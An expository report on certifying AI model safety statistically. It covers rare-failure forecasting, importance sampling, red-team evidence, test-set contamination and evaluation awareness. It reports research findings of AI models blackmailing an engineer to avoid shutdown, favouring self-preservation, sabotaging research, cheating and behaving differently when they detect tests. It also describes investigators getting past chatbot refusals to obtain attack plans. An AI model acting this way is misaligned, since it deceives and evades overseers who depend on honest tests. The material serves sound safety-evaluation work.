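Testing the claim about injuries takes far fewer miles because injury crashes are common enough to count. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 500 injury crashes over the same miles. An 82% reduction leaves 90, and chance alone would probably move that count by no more than about 19 either way, so the true reduction would be roughly 78% to 86%. The main uncertainty is then whether the human drivers are comparable in the roads they use and in how fully they report crashes. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries also requires assuming that the ratio of deaths to injuries is similar for the two kinds of driver.

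The miles may also have been driven by cars running older software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test and the reliability claim to concern the same version of the software. Developers usually update their cars during testing, and they move into new cities. A fleet's total mileage is good evidence about its average record, but weaker evidence about how the latest version will perform on unfamiliar roads.

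Prior evidence could shorten RAND's test. If an assessor were already 90% confident that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers, the conservative formula would require only about 69 million miles without a death. At 50% confidence it would require about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. A developer with enough evidence for 90% confidence could finish the test in a realistic time, but a sceptical regulator might accept only the longer test.

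### Extrapolating from inputs that nearly cause failures

The methods so far record only whether each trial failed. Suppose the chatbot always answers one message safely but fails on another in one of every 1,000 replies, on average. A tester who samples one reply to each will most likely record no failures, even though the second message is riskier. The second message's elicitation probability, the chance that any single sampled reply to it is a failure, is one in 1,000.

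Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, proceed as follows:

1. Draw inputs at random and estimate each one's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful reply directly from the model.
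2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line between the logarithm of that share and the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of inputs expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

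The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, predicts this straight line in the upper tail of many distributions.

Suppose the support company tests 1,000 messages. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points implies that −ln p shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of messages. It falls from 13.8 at 100 messages to 9.2 at 1,000, 6.1 at 10,000 and 4.1 at 100,000. The company should therefore expect 100,000 messages to include one that causes a failure about once in every 60 attempts, even though checking one reply to each of the 1,000 test messages would almost certainly have found no failures.

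Jones and colleagues ran their main test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances, and the researchers used small samples of these to predict the worst request in larger ones. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Underestimates matter most here because they make a model look safer than it is. The method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%.

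Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by so much that the average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The researchers worked mostly with the probability of one exact harmful text, which is easy to calculate but excludes replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they required at least a million replies.

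They also looked at ordinary business use, where no one is trying to cause harm. They wrote system prompts for many assistants and forecast how many would make a model prefer a power-seeking or similar option in a multiple-choice question. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

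A low worst-case probability does not make a deployment safe. If each of a million messages has an elicitation probability of one in a million, no single message looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For these forecasts, when based on 1,000 test inputs, the average error was a factor of about 20.

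The method assumes that inputs in the test and in use come from the same distribution. If users change their behaviour, or attackers adapt to the model, the line no longer describes the inputs the model receives. A rare trigger causes a similar problem if none of the 1,000 test messages contains it. The ten highest scores then don't reflect the trigger, and the forecast can be very low even if the model always fails when the trigger appears.

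It is also unclear whether the line stays straight beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion inputs would mean running them. They hope the trend extends further. Butler and Finelli warned against this hope in their own field, since a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones, and no practical experiment would reveal the error. A forecast also comes without a confidence level, so it cannot replace an upper bound in a certificate. It is more useful as a warning, because if the extended line already passes the permitted rate, the developer has good reason to delay the release even though no trial produced a failure.

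### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Estimating a small probability of harmful output by ordinary sampling takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always generated the most likely next token. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, another open model, the share rose from 1% to 27%. More sampling also changed which models looked safer.

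To reduce the cost, they use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They first alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often. They sample from this altered version and correct for the alteration by weighting every harmful reply by

(probability of the reply under the original model) / (probability of the reply under the altered model)

Harmless replies count as zero, and the average over all the replies estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

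Suppose the original chatbot responds harmfully to a message once in 10,000 samples and the altered one does so once in ten. In the simplest case, every harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the altered version, so each has a weight of 0.001. Among 500 replies from the altered version, about 50 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about one in 10,000, the original chatbot's rate. With 500 replies from the original chatbot, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

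The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of altered version. If the altered version rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original does, most samples will miss that kind and the estimate will usually be too low. If it differs too much from the original, a few replies with large weights can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues reduce both problems by mixing the two models, or by using the altered one to generate only the beginning of a reply. They then choose the combination that performs best on a tenth of the requests.

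The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the comparison left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it shows the method works for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. For some requests the method gave estimates below one in a billion, and nobody has checked these against direct counts.

Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in 200 billion to about one in 700. A very low estimate for one message is therefore poor evidence about other messages that mean the same thing.

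They next used estimates for 30% of these paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of requests already tested, which is easier than predicting the risk from requests nobody has thought of.

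The method also needs access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors could not use it on a commercial model. It depends on a grader that can make mistakes, and so far the researchers have applied it only to single replies from models that do not reason before they answer.

#### From an estimate to an upper bound

Certification requires an upper bound on the failure rate, and engineers have begun to derive one by reweighting test samples. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, explains one such method for robots and vehicles, which DNV researchers helped develop. Testers first fit a statistical model to early trials to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then draw some trials from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, and weight the results to estimate the failure rate in normal operation.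 In simulations of a car's automatic cruise control and of a small drone, this method gave tighter upper bounds than ordinary sampling.

Drawing some trials from normal operation protects against a mistaken search. If half the trials are normal, no result can have a weight above 2, so a single surprising failure cannot dominate the estimate. But reweighting cannot tighten the bound on failures that the search did not anticipate. Suppose the support company splits 3,000 trials equally between ordinary conversations and ones it considers risky, and finds no failures. A kind of failure that the company never thought of could have appeared only in the 1,500 ordinary conversations, so the upper bound for that kind is 0.2%, twice as high as if all 3,000 had been ordinary.

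Targeted sampling can therefore produce a bound below the rule of three only if we assume something about where failures occur. In the cruise-control example, physics supports such an assumption, because crashes happen when the cars are too close or closing too fast. DNV states that its bound also depends on a realistic simulator and a correct description of normal operation. Nobody has an equally good theory of which messages could make a chatbot encourage self-harm.

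### Proving that a risk exists

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by calculating probabilities exactly. For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, so the probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. Their algorithm searches for harmful replies and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful reply, because the search may have missed some, and it can only rise as the search continues. If the grader is correct, this bound is certain, whereas a sampling bound holds only at a stated confidence level.

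In one experiment with a small Llama model, the search was limited to 1,000 generated fragments. Ordinary sampling with the same limit found no harmful reply and gave an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of one. At the higher sampling temperatures, which make replies more varied, the search proved that the probability was at least 0.00003% to 0.00006%. The true probability could be anywhere between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of about 100,000.

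If the search finds no harmful replies, the lower bound is zero. Zero is a valid lower bound for every model, safe or not, so it does not support a claim of absence. An upper bound from the same tree of replies would require showing that almost all the remaining probability belongs to harmless replies. For a long reply, that probability is spread over far too many texts to check, so Nazeri and colleagues still take their upper bounds from ordinary sampling.

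They conclude that harmful replies found in this way show that a model cannot be certified as safe. That is right if the certificate claims that harm is impossible, but too strong if it claims only that harm is rarer than some threshold. If the permitted rate is one in 1,000 conversations, a model can meet it and still have a proven one-in-two-million chance of replying harmfully to a particular prompt. To refute the certificate, a tester would have to show that the total probability of harmful replies, weighted by how often each prompt occurs in use, exceeds the threshold. The method may be more useful for finding harmful replies that the developer can use in further training.

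### When a failed search counts as evidence

Red-teamers also look for failures directly, by hand or with software that generates and refines attempts. Finding none is strong evidence that a model is acceptable only if the same search would usually find failures in an unacceptable model and rarely in an acceptable one.

Kaur's formula needs two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a search succeeds against an unacceptable model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The evidence from one failed search, in bits, is

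κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unacceptable. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, κ is zero, even if both are 90%. A red team that reports only how often its attacks succeed therefore omits half of the information a reader needs.

Red-teamers can measure q₁ by running the search on positive controls. Suppose the support company builds 20 chatbots that sometimes encourage self-harm. Its red team reports the behaviour in 16 of them, and in two of 20 other chatbots that the company has good reason to consider acceptable. Then q₁ is 80%, q₀ is 10%, and one failed search divides the odds that the new chatbot is unacceptable by 4.5, which is about 2.2 bits of evidence.

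Both figures are uncertain because there are so few controls. At 95% confidence for each, the true q₁ could be as low as 60% and q₀ as high as 28%. With those values, a failed search divides the odds by only 1.8. The company would need two failed searches to reduce the odds tenfold under the first estimates, and four under the cautious ones.

The searches would also have to be independent. Kaur requires each repetition to use a different operator or random seed and to carry nothing over from earlier attempts. Even then, two teams with the same training may overlook the same kinds of failure, so the second search would add less than the formula implies.

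Measuring q₀ is harder than measuring q₁ because it requires models that are known to be acceptable, and establishing that is the original problem. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ where a direct estimate is impossible, since this can only understate the evidence. The positive controls may also be unrepresentative, because developers usually create them by deliberately training in a behaviour, and one that arose by accident could be harder to find. If the new chatbot can recognise a test and the controls cannot, the q₁ measured on the controls is too high for the chatbot.

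A search for failures also cannot replace random sampling. Jones and colleagues note that optimising inputs can uncover failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it explores the wrong kind of input. To estimate how often the model fails with customers, testers therefore need trials that resemble customers' conversations.

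## Whether a held-out test set stays unseen and representative

A test's upper bound on how often a model shows the harmful behaviour applies to real use only if the developer has not fitted the model to the test inputs and those inputs resemble the ones the model will receive in use. If either condition fails, running more trials of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its bias.

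A test set that is both unseen and representative can be hard to find. The support company's chat logs probably resemble its future conversations more closely than anything a clinician could write, but the company may have trained the new version on those logs. Scenarios that clinicians wrote last week are new to the model, but customers may never write anything like them.

### Training on the test, or on something close to it

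Language models learn from text collected from the web, so a published test can end up in the training data. A model trained on the test prompts with good answers may handle those prompts well and still fail on others. Comparing the dates of pretraining and test publication is a simple safeguard. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Claude models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included the published scenarios.

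A developer can also train on near-copies of a test without using any of its items. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately. Their test consists of fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal by unethical means. In the best-known one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

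The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model resisted the temptation. They then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 near-copies in which the model resists | 15% |
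| A similar amount, with the model also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's results on a broader, held-out automated assessment. An auditor who saw only the original test would have seen misbehaviour fall from 22% to about 1%, with no sign that it continued elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

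The advice chats contained only 3 million tokens (fragments of text), compared with 85 million for the largest set of near-copies, and the model trained on them also did better on the broader assessment. In these chats the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they look quite different from the test. The researchers compared many datasets on the same test, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. But a fall from 22% to 1% is probably too large to be explained that way, and the broader assessment provides a separate check.

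Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original blackmail test, but some of these scores are better evidence than others. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of that test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. A certificate should therefore disclose any training on inputs that resemble the test, because readers cannot infer this from the score.

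Such training doesn't always invalidate a test. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. If the support company trains on last year's conversations and tests on a random sample of this year's, it can still certify the chatbot for this year's traffic. The test becomes unreliable when a few scenarios stand in for a much wider range of situations and the developer trains only on situations like those few.

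### Picking the best of many versions

Using a test set to choose between versions also makes it unreliable for estimating the chosen version's failure rate, as the earlier example of five candidate versions showed. Suppose the support company runs 20 versions of its chatbot through the same 1,000 conversations and releases the one with the fewest failures. Every version has a true failure rate of 1%, so each should fail about ten times, but the counts vary by chance. If the results are independent, the best version will have between four and five failures on average, a rate of about 0.46%, which is less than half the true one. In 1,000 new conversations, the same version should fail about ten times.

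The false certificates are more worrying. At 95% confidence, up to four failures in 1,000 trials support a claim of "below 1%". A single version with a 1% failure rate has four or fewer failures only 2.9% of the time, but the best of 20 such versions does so 44% of the time. Versions of one model probably tend to fail on the same inputs, which would make the effect smaller.

If the company fixes its list of 20 versions in advance, it can use the Bonferroni correction and require each version to pass at 99.75% confidence. Each version can then fail at most once in 1,000 conversations, instead of four times.

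Development rarely follows a fixed list, though. Engineers read the failed conversations, change the training data or the system prompt to prevent those failures, and run the test again. Each new version then depends on earlier results from the same test set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated how misleading this can be. They generated records with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every record one of two labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They split the records into a training set and a test set of 10,000 each, and kept only the attributes that appeared to predict the label in both.

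A classifier built from 500 of these attributes was right more than 63% of the time on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The test set was large enough that ordinary sampling error was only about half a percentage point. The other 13 points came from using the test set twice, first to choose the attributes and then to measure the classifier's accuracy.

### The reusable holdout and its cost

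Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout that lets a developer use one test set many times. The developer never sees the test set and can only query it through a program. Applied to the chatbot, it would work as follows:

1. The company measures a version's failure rate on a development set, which it can inspect freely.
2. The program measures the same version on the secret test set and compares the two rates.
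3. If the rates are close, the program returns the development-set rate. The company learns only that the rate held up.
4. If the rates are further apart than a set threshold, the program returns the test-set rate with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the company learns very little about individual test items and cannot fit later versions to them. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with this procedure, reusing the test set no longer inflated the reported accuracy.

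The main drawback is low precision. The required size of the test set grows with 1/τ², where τ is the largest error the company will tolerate. With 20 versions, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires roughly 11,000/τ² trials, or about 11 billion conversations for a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their simulation used only 10,000 test records. But the accuracy reported in that simulation could be off by up to four percentage points, which is far too coarse for certifying a failure rate below 0.1%.

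They also analyse a scheme that returns only yes or no, which suits certificates better. Suppose an auditor tells the company only whether each version passed, and stops at the first pass. Until then the company has heard only "fail", so it cannot tailor the next version to particular test conversations. The risk of a false certificate is therefore no greater than if the company had listed its versions in advance, and the Bonferroni correction is sufficient. For a threshold of 0.1%, a secret set of 5,989 conversations could be used for up to 20 attempts, provided that a version passes only if none of the conversations shows the harmful behaviour.

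That guarantee depends on the conversations staying secret. If the auditor tests the model on the company's servers, the company could record every message. It may be simpler to choose a version on the development set and then test it once on new conversations, which takes 2,995 clean trials to meet the same threshold. If that version fails, the company needs another new set and a correction for the extra attempt.

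### Linking the test to real use

A secret test set may still be unrepresentative. The inputs that cause failures can be rare in testing and common in use. Kaur points out that finding no failures in testing therefore puts an upper bound on the failure rate in use only under an assumption that links the two distributions of inputs.

One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in testing. Then:

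failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in testing

If w is 10, the support chatbot's 3,000 clean conversations give an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate in use, instead of 0.10%. The assumption fails completely for any kind of input that the test omits. Suppose 5% of customers attach a screenshot and no test conversation includes one. The chatbot could fail in every conversation with a screenshot, so the company can't claim a failure rate below about 5%, even if the test represents all other conversations perfectly.

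Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two measures of similarity, one based on the words in each prompt and the other on a neural network that represents a sentence's meaning as numbers. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity to one another of 0.18 on the word-based measure and 0.19 on the meaning-based measure. Their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055, respectively.

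Some of this gap is inevitable, because requests for harmful help will usually resemble one another more than they resemble questions about cooking or code. A difference in wording also doesn't show that a model fails at different rates on the two kinds of input. Kaur's second finding, which may be more useful to a certifier, is that the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries on two measures of the distance between whole sets of prompts. Passing both benchmarks therefore doesn't replace testing on a sample of real use.

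Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. That is the right comparison for the support chatbot, whose certificate concerns ordinary customers. For a claim that a model won't help attackers, the target distribution is what attackers send, and AdvBench might be quite close to it. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

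### Chatbots that refused at first

Testers can also imitate attackers without telling the developer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, did this in spring 2026 with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes four tests, one per platform. Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios: planning an attack to cause mass casualties or planning one to cause economic harm.

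According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-up messages based on each platform's replies. In less than 12 hours per platform, they obtained information from all four that GAO, after consulting experts, judged viable for an attack. Every platform's safeguards had been active, refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account.

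All four platforms would have passed a test that graded only their replies to the prewritten prompts. Grading every reply separately could also have made the safeguards look effective. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company classified about a third of its replies to more than 300 of GAO's prompts as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as steering the user towards something less harmful.

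A certificate covering misuse should count a whole exchange as one trial, as Kaur recommends for red-team campaigns. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per response, so ChatGPT would meet a pass mark of 99%. But the investigators needed only a few useful replies, and if the whole exchange is one trial, the result is one failure in one trial.

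The prewritten prompts may have failed because developers had already trained their models to refuse such prompts, or because the improvised messages were more persuasive. GAO's tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result supports Kaur's advice to report success rates for both new and known attacks.

Four tests cannot establish how often such attempts succeed, and they provide little evidence of how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could already do. GAO notes that the information was not new, although the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Grok's result may also not apply to users outside the United States or on free accounts. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that the tested output came from paid accounts in the United States and that it has separate moderation policies for these accounts. A certificate should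 therefore state which accounts it covers.

### New test items for each release

Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets private and control access to them. This would make leakage less likely and stop developers from tuning their models to the test items. It would not make the items representative, so these bodies would also need recent information about how people use the model. Resampled real conversations could provide that information, if the developer sets them aside before training.

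Each release should also be tested on some new items, because developers fix the failures that earlier tests revealed. After Claude models had improved on the original blackmail test, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog explored other simulated workplaces. They found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. These cases don't show how common such behaviour is, but none of them would have shown up in the blackmail test.

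New items make it harder to compare releases, since a lower failure rate might just mean that the new items are easier. Testers can check this by running the old model on the new set. They can also run the new model on both sets. If it does much better than the old model on the old items but no better on the new ones, the developer has probably fitted it to the old items.

Testers should also reword the items. Kaur cites attacks that succeed by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or turning it into role-play, and wants developers to report how consistently a model behaves across such versions. Adding these versions does more to widen the range of inputs a test covers than to tighten its bound on how often the harmful behaviour occurs.

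Sometimes a test needs to change the setting as well as the wording. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions. When a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, it gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to two of them. An auditor who knew about the insecure code would have had good reason to try that prompt, so auditors need to know what a model was trained on, including data whose effects the developer later tried to counteract.

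### When a certificate should expire

A certificate should state which changes to the system would invalidate it, such as adding new tools. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training used chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues report that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents that act through tools. Finding no harmful behaviour in chat tests would therefore have been poor evidence about how the same model behaves as an agent.

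Changes that seem cosmetic can also affect a model's behaviour. In one research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If a support company tests its chatbot under one name and launches it under another, the failure rate after launch may differ from the one it measured.

The support chatbot's certificate could reasonably expire when any of the following happens:

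- the company retrains or replaces the model
- it changes the system prompt, the filters or the tools
- someone publishes the test conversations, or the company trains on them or on near-copies
- the chatbot starts serving a new country or a new kind of customer
- a fixed period, such as six months, has passed

The fixed period is a precaution against gradual changes in what customers write. Its length is a matter of judgement, and a company with stable traffic could justify a longer period.

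All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring tests. If so, GAO's findings may no longer describe the current products, but a test that found no problems that spring would be equally out of date.

Strict expiry rules can require a lot of new test data. If the support company changed its system prompt every month and repeated the whole test each time, it would need about 36,000 new clean conversations a year to keep claiming a failure rate below 0.1%. It could reduce that number by grouping its changes into a few releases. It could also argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies after a small change, and use that evidence as the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference, which would shorten each test. But the company would have to justify that belief for the changed system, and a higher failure rate after only a change of name suggests that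 it should be cautious about calling any change small.

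## Whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use

A certificate can become invalid because the chatbot or its customers change. It can also be wrong from the first day, if the chatbot recognises that it is being tested and responds more carefully than it would to a customer. A model's ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness.

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes evaluation awareness from an ordinary mismatch between a test and real use. A model asked to design a company's security systems in a test may believe the task is real, yet still behave differently in the actual job if the test left out something the job includes. Testers can fix this mismatch by adding what was missing. With evaluation awareness, the model can fail at different rates on the same request from a tester and a customer because it has detected some sign of the test, such as a customer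 name that appears in every scenario.

Suppose the support chatbot fails in one of every 200 conversations it treats as real, and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises all 3,000 test conversations, the company sees no failures and calculates an upper bound of 0.10% on the failure rate, a fifth of the true rate. With 30,000 such conversations, the bound would fall to 0.01%, even further below the true rate. This is the hidden-trigger case of Santos-Grueiro's theorem, except that the test itself is the trigger, so nobody has to plant one. The same test can also stop working on a new model, which may recognise scenarios that the previous model treated as real.

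### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use, may say so in its reply or written reasoning, and may behave differently because it recognises the test. Only the change in behaviour directly biases a certificate, since a model that recognised every test but behaved the same anyway would give accurate results.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could recognise tests by having a separate copy of the model classify each transcript as a test or real traffic. To measure how often the model mentioned tests, they used a monitor to search its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which is a test of conduct rather than ability. Another monitor looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the task.

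| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

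The classifications do not show that the model noticed the test while it was working. The classifier was asked a direct question, could read the whole transcript, and relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Counting how often the model mentions a test can be just as misleading, because the model may notice a test without mentioning it. On the reward-hacking tests, the classifier recognised every transcript as a test, but the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

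The classifier also flagged about one in 19 real conversations, mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It flagged replayed conversations no more often, which is good evidence that replaying real traffic removes the obvious signs of a test. This was a favourable case, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversations might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own.

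Models seem to recognise tests more often as they improve. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, tested Chinese models on fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that the models' awareness of being tested rose from near zero to close to the level of US models within a few months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to a report on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's lower score to weaker reasoning, so its successors may well score higher. A certifier can treat these scores as a sign of a possible problem, but can't use them to work out how far to adjust a failure rate.

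In December 2026, OpenAI also said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Besides running fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour.

Counting how often a model mentions a test becomes less reliable if training changes what the model writes down. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026, OpenAI) examines a stage of o3's training that rewarded ability and included no alignment tests. During that stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Between the end of that stage and release, in a scenario that puts the model under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming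 (reasoning about tests or graders) fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which happened.

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, could not meaningfully assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being tested was so high. Declining to give a verdict was reasonable. Such awareness doesn't prove that a test result is wrong, but an evaluator who can't estimate its effect on behaviour has no good basis for relying on the result.

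### What the 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 means

Anthropic also looks inside the model for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit using interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something people can read. A judge then scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

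This score measures what the model does rather than counting mentions. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the behaviour. In cheema's view, confusing wording and incomplete results also make it unclear how common awareness was.

The missing direction and size matter more for a certificate. The "concrete choice" could be refusing a harmful request that the model would otherwise have granted, or doing something reckless that it would have avoided if it had thought the consequences were real. The 43% is therefore compatible with audit failure rates that are too low, too high or about right.

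Discarding the affected transcripts would not solve the problem. If an audit produces 1,000 transcripts without a failure and the auditor drops 430 of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.30% to 0.52%. However, the scenarios that tempt a model most strongly are probably also the most artificial, so the remaining 570 transcripts may come mainly from mild scenarios.

### Experiments that change the model's belief

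A more direct approach is to change how the model represents its situation and measure its behaviour again. Researchers can do this by editing the prompt or by steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's activations while it runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, misbehaved more often when researchers steered it away from awareness that it was being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI cite it as a case where such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A certificate based on the unsteered runs could therefore have understated how often the model would fail if it believed the same scenarios were real.

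Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the model's system card discussed in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one awareness pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing other patterns, or random ones, had much smaller effects.

The random controls matter because steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open model, favoured its own preservation. Steering lowered the rate from 33.2% to 22.4% in one direction and to 27.0% in the opposite direction. If steering had acted only through the model's beliefs, opposite directions should have had opposite effects, so some of the change probably came from the disturbance itself or from chance.

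Editing the prompt avoids that difficulty and needs no access to the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the start of a task designed to tempt a model into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%.

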